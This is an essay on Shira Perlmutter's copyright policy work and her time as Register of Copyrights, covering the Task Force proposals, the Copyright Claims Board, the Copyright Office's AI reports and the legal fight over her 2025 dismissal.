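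**Resale.** Under the first sale doctrine, someone who buys a book can lend it, give it away or sell it without permission. The doctrine limits the copyright owner's right to control distribution but not the right to control copying, and sending a file makes a new copy. Supporters of digital resale proposed software that would delete the seller's file during the transfer. The Task Force doubted that this could work reliably and worried that perfect second-hand copies would compete with new ones. According to Band (2016), a lawyer who represents libraries, the Task Force also found the loss to consumers hard to measure and thought the market had responded with services such as Netflix, which give access to large collections.

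It recommended no amendment, but said one might be appropriate if publishers' terms prevented libraries from lending or preserving e-books. It also called for companies to explain more clearly what customers get when they click "buy", since many receive only a licence. A California law that took effect in 2025 requires such disclosure.

A copyright owner who wins a lawsuit can usually choose statutory damages instead of proving a loss. These range from $750 to $30,000 for each work infringed, though a court can award up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful or as little as $200 if it was innocent. Three juries heard the case of Jammie Thomas-Rasset, a Minnesota woman who had shared 24 songs, and their awards ranged from $222,000 to $1.92 million. For a large online service, even the minimum can be ruinous. If a court holds the service liable for its users' infringement of a million works,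 damages at $750 per work total $750 million.

The Task Force proposed three amendments. The first would give judges and juries a list of factors to consider, including the actual harm and the defendant's finances, to make awards more consistent. The second would let defendants claim the lower "innocent" rate even when the work carried a copyright notice, which normally rules that out. The third would let courts depart from the per-work formula when an online service was liable for its users' infringement of many works but had not acted wilfully. The Task Force also supported a small-claims tribunal with a cap on damages, which would help owners who could not afford federal court and reduce the risk for the people they sued.

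These proposals are the best evidence against the idea that Perlmutter had remained an advocate for the record companies, which had brought the case against Thomas-Rasset. Public Knowledge welcomed the White Paper eight months before the group accused the Copyright Office of industry bias. However, the USPTO produced the paper jointly with the NTIA, and it contained nothing for users on digital resale. It also rejected libraries' request for wider relief from damages when they believed in good faith that their copying was fair.

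### What Congress enacted

| Proposal the Task Force supported | Result |
|---|---|
| Phone unlocking | Enacted in August 2014 |
| Music licensing reform | Enacted in 2018 as the Music Modernization Act |
| Small-claims tribunal | Enacted in December 2020, with a limit of $30,000 per case |
| Felony penalties for illegal streaming | Enacted in December 2020, for commercial piracy services only |
| Performance right for recordings on the radio | Not enacted |
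| Factors for setting statutory damages | Not enacted |
| Wider access to the "innocent" rate | Not enacted |
| Departure from the per-work formula for online services | Not enacted |

The laws that passed partly support Perlmutter's view of how to legislate. The phone-unlocking law was narrow, and she called it a relatively easy lift because it restored an earlier exemption. The Music Modernization Act was the kind of package she recommended. It gave streaming services a single licence covering nearly all songs, songwriters a better way to collect royalties, and owners of pre-1972 recordings federal protection. The small-claims and streaming measures passed as part of a year-end spending bill and depended less on a bargain over copyright.

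The damages amendments were just as narrow and made no progress. Both sides had praised the White Paper, but for different reasons. According to Standeford, Ed Black of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, saw a step toward ending "jackpot judgments", while David Hirschmann of the US Chamber of Commerce praised it for reaffirming "core copyright principles". Copyright owners had little reason to support amendments that would mostly weaken their position in court. The Task Force had not paired the amendments with anything owners wanted, which was a serious omission by Perlmutter's account of what kind of legislation passes.

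Even if Congress had adopted the proposals, they might have done little in the largest cases. The proposed flexibility covered only non-wilful infringement. In 2019 a jury found the internet provider Cox's conduct wilful and ordered it to pay record companies $1 billion over about 10,000 works, though an appeals court later threw out the award.

Voluntary action was quicker but achieved less. The takedown forum finished in April 2015, a few months late, with a non-binding list of good, bad and "situational" practices. It did not settle the dispute, and in May 2020 the Copyright Office concluded that the DMCA's system had tilted too far against copyright owners. The American graduated-response programme closed in January 2017. The pragmatic approach produced results while Congress was stuck, but mostly where the parties already wanted to agree.

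### The 2019 questions about AI

The Green Paper had left out the copyright implications of data mining, the computer analysis of large collections of text or other data, because the topic was still emerging. The USPTO took up a related subject in October 2019 in its *Request for Comments on Intellectual Property Protection for Artificial Intelligence Innovation*. The third of its thirteen questions concerned AI that learns by "ingesting large volumes of copyrighted material". The agency asked whether the statute and case law, including fair use, adequately addressed the legality of this practice, and whether authors should receive recognition for such use of their works.

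The USPTO received 98 responses and summarised them in a report in October 2020. White & Case's *USPTO publishes report on public views on artificial intelligence and IP Policy* (2020) reports that some commenters said copying works to train a system might infringe copyright, and that fair use might or might not excuse it. Others thought the law should permit training but that authors should be paid. A small group wanted courts to presume that training was fair use, because they thought this would encourage innovation. Most thought existing infringement law was sufficient.

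That majority is less informative than it looks, because people who expect courts to excuse AI training and people who expect courts to forbid it can both call the law adequate. Fair use depends on the facts of each case, so agreeing to rely on it left open the main question of whether training is lawful. The comment period also closed in January 2020, nearly three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so few authors had yet seen what such systems could produce.

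Perlmutter ran the agency's policy office throughout, so she was probably involved, but the published record credits other people. Andrei Iancu, the USPTO's director, signed the request, which listed a member of his office as the contact. He and his deputy, Laura Peter, announced the request on the agency's blog and spoke for the agency in its press release on the report. The report describes its authors only as a team of experts from across the USPTO. The report is therefore weak evidence of what Perlmutter thought about AI before she became Register and had to address the question herself.

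### Appointment as Register

Under the Copyright Act, the Librarian of Congress appoints the Register, who works under the Librarian's direction and supervision. The President nominates the Librarian and the Senate confirms the choice, but neither has a formal say in who becomes Register. In 2017 the House of Representatives passed a bill, 378–48, to make the Register a presidential appointee too, but the Senate did not pass it.

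The House acted after Carla Hayden, the new Librarian, removed Maria Pallante as Register in October 2016. Karyn Temple served as acting Register for more than two years before Hayden gave her the permanent post in March 2019. Her roughly nine months in that post were the only time in four years that the Copyright Office had a permanent head. She left that December to become general counsel of the Motion Picture Association, the film studios' trade group, and Maria Strong became acting Register.

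Hayden announced on 21 September 2020 that she had chosen Perlmutter, citing her knowledge of domestic and international copyright law and her experience of "finding common ground on complex issues". Perlmutter took office in late October as the fourteenth Register.

Nearly everyone with a stake in copyright congratulated her, though they praised different things. In Next TV's *Ex-Time Warner Exec To Head Copyright Office* (2020), Charles Rivkin of the Motion Picture Association pointed to her commitment to the rights of creators. Mary Rasenberger of the Authors Guild said she understood "the central role of authors in the copyright equation". The American Library Association spoke of her expertise and hoped for a better digital system of registration and records, and the technology companies' association also emphasised modernisation. The National Association of Broadcasters supported her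 as well, although her Green Paper had backed the radio royalty its members opposed.

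## Her work as Register, and the attempt to remove her

Perlmutter took over an office whose daily work is keeping records. In fiscal year 2025 it registered 415,780 copyright claims and recorded 12,310 documents covering about 5.7 million works. Recordation means filing a contract or similar document, such as an agreement to sell a song catalogue, so that the public can find out who owns the rights. The Office launched an online recordation system in April 2020, six months before she arrived, and opened it to everyone in 2022. In *Testimony of Shira Perlmutter* (2026), she told a Senate subcommittee that nearly 90% of these documents now arrive electronically and that the public record appears within days instead of months.

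Registration still runs on a system from 2008. Perlmutter warned the senators that plans to speed up its replacement were at risk unless Congress provided more money in fiscal 2028. The average wait for a registration had fallen to 2.5 months before the government shutdown of autumn 2025, but the resulting backlog raised it to 4.1 months.

### The Copyright Claims Board

Two months after she became Register, Congress created the Copyright Claims Board, the small-claims tribunal that her USPTO team had supported, and she had to build it. The Office hired staff, set up a filing website and wrote more than a dozen regulations. The Board opened in June 2022. Taking part is voluntary, so if a respondent opts out, the claimant must either sue in federal court or drop the claim.

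By the end of March 2026 the Board had received 1,920 claims, according to the Copyright Claims Board's *CCB Statistics and FAQs* (2026). Most of the claims that had closed never reached a decision on the dispute:

| Outcome | Claims |
|---|---|
| Dismissed for failing the Board's initial review | 787 |
| Dismissed because the claimant filed no valid proof of serving the respondent | 272 |
| Respondent opted out | 168 |
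| Settled | 155 |
| Withdrawn, with no known settlement | 154 |
| Final determination | 47 |

In February 2026 the Office sent Congress a report that called the Board "quite successful" but acknowledged delays, according to Law360's *Copyright Claims Board Called Successful Despite Delays* (2026). The Office has grounds for calling it successful. Two-thirds of claimants are individuals without lawyers, few of whom could have afforded federal court, and IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Report* (2026) notes that filings rose from 1.3 a day in the first year to 1.7 in the fourth. But about four claims in ten had failed the initial review, which checks such things as whether the claimant has applied to register the work. Bricker's *What Does the Report Card from the Copyright Claims Board Tell Us?* puts the average award at about $3,600 and the average proceeding at 518 days, which is slow for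 a tribunal that Congress meant to be quick. The Office asked Congress to let one officer instead of three decide standard cases, and to make it easier to serve a respondent.

### Works made with AI

In October 2022 two senators asked the Copyright Office what it planned to do about AI. The Office began with its own registration practice, since people were already applying to register works made partly with image and text generators. In guidance issued in March 2023, it told applicants to identify AI-generated material and exclude it from the claim. Someone who writes a story and illustrates it with generated images can register the text, and perhaps the arrangement of text and pictures, but not the images. By May 2026 the Office had registered more than 7,000 claims with such exclusions.

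The Copyright Office then issued a notice of inquiry about AI in August 2023. It drew more than 10,000 comments, about a hundred times as many as the USPTO's earlier questions about AI. The comments came from all 50 states and 67 countries, and one was from a middle school class. The Office answered them in a three-part report.

Part 1, from July 2024, is about digital replicas, which are realistic but false videos, images or recordings of a person. Copyright protects a singer's recordings but not her voice, so someone who synthesises the voice may not infringe anything. The Office called for a new federal right against knowingly distributing unauthorised replicas, and wanted it to protect everyone, not only celebrities. It also recommended exceptions for free speech, protection for online services, and limits on a person's power to sign the right away. A bill on the subject, the NO FAKES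 Act, was before both chambers of Congress when Perlmutter testified in May 2026.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (January 2025) addresses when someone who uses AI holds copyright in the output. It concludes that existing law can settle the matter without new legislation. Authors do not lose protection by using AI as a tool, and an illustrator who feeds in her own drawing keeps her rights in whatever remains visible in the result. Purely AI-generated material gets no copyright, and prompts alone do not give the user enough control to qualify, at least with the technology then generally available.

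The Office had already applied the reasoning behind that last conclusion in 2023, when it refused to register a prize-winning picture that Jason Allen had made with the image generator Midjourney. Allen said he had entered at least 624 prompts and revisions, but the Office refused because he would not exclude the generated material. This conclusion is the one most likely to become outdated, because image tools have been moving towards finer control, and a user who can direct every detail of an image has a better claim to authorship than one who keeps asking until something good appears. The Office left room to revise the conclusion by tying it to current technology and promising to keep its findings under review.

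Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied to register an image and named his AI system as its only author. The Copyright Office refused, and in March 2025 a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, ruling that the Copyright Act requires a human author. In 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Because Thaler's application named no human author, the court did not decide how much a person has to contribute, which is what most users of AI tools need to know.

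### The training report

Part 3 concerns the training of generative AI models on huge collections of text, images or music, much of it under copyright. Developers copy works when they download them, when they assemble them into a dataset and during training. The Office found that several of these steps involve acts reserved to copyright owners, so whether the copying is legal usually depends on fair use.

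The Copyright Office concluded that training AI models on copyrighted works will be fair use in some circumstances and not in others. Noncommercial research is likely to be fair if the model cannot reproduce parts of the works. A company is unlikely to succeed with a fair use defence if it copies books from a pirate site, could reasonably have bought a licence, and sells a system whose output competes with those books. Most cases fall in between, and the Office left them to the courts. It recommended giving voluntary licensing time to develop before the government intervened.

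The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) came out on 9 May as a "pre-publication version". In a notice at the front, the Office promised a final version "in the near future" and said it expected no substantive changes. Perlmutter was still citing the pre-publication version a year later, and the Office appears not to have published a final one by December 2026.

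The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that the Copyright Office has not been a neutral advocate and that its AI report "severely bungled" the issue. Mullin (2026) made these criticisms for the group in *Congress Just Rushed Through a Disastrous Copyright Office Overhaul*, which Techdirt reprinted.

The report's theory of market dilution is the part most open to that charge. Courts usually measure market harm by asking whether people will buy the copy instead of the original. The Office went further. In its example, if thousands of AI-generated romance novels reach the market, human authors will probably sell fewer books, even if no generated book copies a sentence of theirs. The objection is that copyright has never protected a genre or a style. A human novelist who has read every romance in the library is free to compete with their authors, and it is not obvious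 why a model's user should be worse off.

The report answers that the statute does not limit the market factor to sales lost to copies, and that AI systems produce competing material at a speed and scale no human can match. The Office admitted that it was in uncharted territory. It also declined to judge any particular case and accepted that some training is fair use, which makes the report less one-sided than Mullin suggests. Still, dilution is a new theory that would favour copyright owners in a great many cases, so EFF's objection is understandable.

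Two federal judges in California disagreed about dilution in June 2025, although both held that the training before them was fair use. One dismissed the theory in a case against Anthropic, while the other endorsed it in a case against Meta but found that the plaintiffs had not proved the harm. On 29 September 2026 a federal appeals court rejected a fair use defence in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. Madigan (2026) reads the ruling as a warning to AI companies in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, though Ross had built a legal search tool, not a generative model. A trial judge in New York is now considering similar arguments in the combined lawsuits against OpenAI, where the Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, has filed a brief against the company.

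### What she asks of Congress

The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that favours strong intellectual property rights, honoured Perlmutter in December 2026 and published an interview with her. In Watts (2026), *Shira Perlmutter Honored for Years of Service to IP Community*, she says that the 1976 Copyright Act is "still vital and able to address most current challenges", including those that AI raises. She then lists five changes she considers ripe for legislation:

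- a federal right against unauthorised digital replicas, as Part 1 recommended;
- payment for owners and performers when radio stations broadcast their recordings;
- "no-fault" injunctions, which let a court order internet providers to block foreign piracy sites without deciding whether the providers are liable;
- simpler procedures at the Copyright Claims Board;
- permanent exemptions from the DMCA's ban on breaking digital locks, where the Librarian has granted temporary ones repeatedly, for example for repair, accessibility and security research.

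She had given the Senate the same list in May. Only the replica right concerns AI, and the list does not mention training. That fits the reports, which found existing law adequate for AI-generated works and recommended giving licensing markets time. Her testimony was a little more cautious than the interview, since she told senators that AI might need further legislation depending on how the case law, technology and markets developed.

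The most contentious request is likely to be site blocking, which was part of the reason SOPA failed in 2012. Perlmutter says dozens of countries now use site-blocking injunctions and that they work. She told the Senate that an American version should be narrow, with clear thresholds and a judge weighing the interests on each side. The exemptions for digital locks would instead help users, such as people who repair devices or rely on reading software.

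### The dismissals

President Trump dismissed Carla Hayden, the Librarian of Congress, on 8 May 2025. The Copyright Office released the training report the next day, and on 10 May the White House emailed Perlmutter to say that her job was over. The administration then named Todd Blanche, the Deputy Attorney General, as acting Librarian, and another Justice Department official, Paul Perkins, as acting Register. Perlmutter sued on 22 May.

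Because of the timing, many people believe the report led to her dismissal. Joseph Morelle, the senior Democrat on the House committee that oversees the Library, said she had refused to "rubber-stamp" Elon Musk's efforts to train AI on copyrighted works. The Constitutional Accountability Center, a legal group that supports her in court, says on its *Perlmutter v. Blanche* page that the administration was "seemingly" punishing her for the report.

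The allegation is plausible but unproven. The email gave no reason. Hayden had lost her job the day before the report appeared, so Perlmutter's removal may have been part of a wider attempt to take control of the Library. The Office attributed the report's early release to interest from Congress and others, but staff who had just seen Hayden dismissed would also have had a reason to publish while they could. Perlmutter's main legal arguments do not depend on why she was removed.

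### The lawsuit

Judge Timothy Kelly refused Perlmutter a temporary restraining order in May 2025 and a preliminary injunction in July, because he thought she had not shown that she would suffer irreparable harm while the case went on. She appealed, and on 10 September a divided panel of the D.C. Circuit allowed her to stay in office until it decided the appeal.

The government asked the Supreme Court to suspend that order. In November the justices put off a decision until they had ruled on two other dismissals. Roll Call's *Supreme Court says Library of Congress official can stay in job* (2026) reports that they issued those rulings on 29 June 2026. They held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that a president can remove members of agency boards even where a statute requires good cause, and in *Trump v. Cook* that members of the Federal Reserve's board must receive at least some process before being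 removed. The next day they refused the government's request about Perlmutter in a two-sentence order that was "not a ruling on the merits".

Perlmutter argues that a lawful Librarian could dismiss her but the President cannot do it directly, because the power to remove normally goes with the power to appoint, which belongs to the Librarian. Nor could Blanche, she says, because the statute that lets presidents fill vacancies temporarily covers executive agencies, and the Library of Congress is not one. The appeals court found the underlying separation-of-powers argument persuasive. The Register's main job is to advise Congress, and a president who can dismiss her at will can influence what Congress hears.

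The government argues that the Library, whatever its name, does executive work when it applies copyright law, and the Constitution gives executive power to the President. The Register issues binding regulations and decides who gets a registration, and the Librarian grants exemptions from the DMCA. The government can also cite the D.C. Circuit's own 2012 decision, in which the court described the Library as part of the executive branch when it exercises its copyright powers. The court relied on the President's control of the Librarian to uphold the system for appointing the judges who set royalty rates. *Slaughter* also helps the government, because if the President can dismiss officials whom Congress tried to protect, it would be odd if an official with no such protection were safe.

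The case is hard because both descriptions of the Copyright Office are accurate. The government's position seems weaker on Blanche's appointment. Even if the Library exercises executive power for constitutional purposes, Congress may not have included it among the "executive agencies" in the vacancies statute. The government therefore needs the court to accept that the President can name an acting Librarian without that statute, or can dismiss the Register himself.

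The parties returned to the D.C. Circuit in the autumn. In September the Constitutional Accountability Center filed a brief for Morelle and Jamie Raskin, the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, arguing that Congress had deliberately made the Register a legislative officer under the Librarian's control. In an October brief, the government argued that *Cook* does not entitle Perlmutter to stay in office while the case continues, according to Law360's *Trump Says Copyright Chief Can't Stay In Office Amid Appeal*. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December. The appeal concerns only whether she should hold the post during the litigation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Music Piracy, AI Lawsuits Top 2026 Copyright Litigation Calendar*, so the court's decision may not end the dispute.

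### H.R. 6028

Congress could change the rules before the courts finish. On 8 June 2026 the House passed H.R. 6028, the Legislative Branch Agencies Clarification Act, by voice vote. Roll Call's *House votes to take over librarian of Congress appointment power* (2026) reports that the bill, sponsored by the Virginia Republican Morgan Griffith, would have Congress appoint the Librarian instead of the President. The President would appoint the Register, subject to Senate confirmation. The bill would also end the Library's supervision of the Copyright Office and transfer several of the Librarian's powers to the Register.

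The argument for the bill is that an official who writes binding rules for the music, film and technology industries should answer to an elected president and face questions from the Senate. The bill would also make the Library more clearly part of Congress, and the constitutional argument in Perlmutter's lawsuit would largely cease to apply to her successors. Some copyright owners also dislike having a library in charge of the Office, because libraries are large users of copyrighted works and have their own interests.

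Mullin objects that the bill would make an influential office more political and remove one of the few checks on it. Industries would lobby over each nomination, and a Register with more power would no longer have a Librarian above her to speak for readers and researchers. As the events of 2025 illustrate, a Register whom the President could dismiss at will would also have good reason to hesitate before publishing a report the White House might dislike. Congress relies on those reports when it writes copyright law.

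The Senate does not appear to have acted on the bill. *The Future of the Library of Congress*, a mid-November episode of the Internet Archive and Authors Alliance podcast Future Knowledge, still described the restructuring as a set of proposals. The bill will lapse if the Senate does not pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027.
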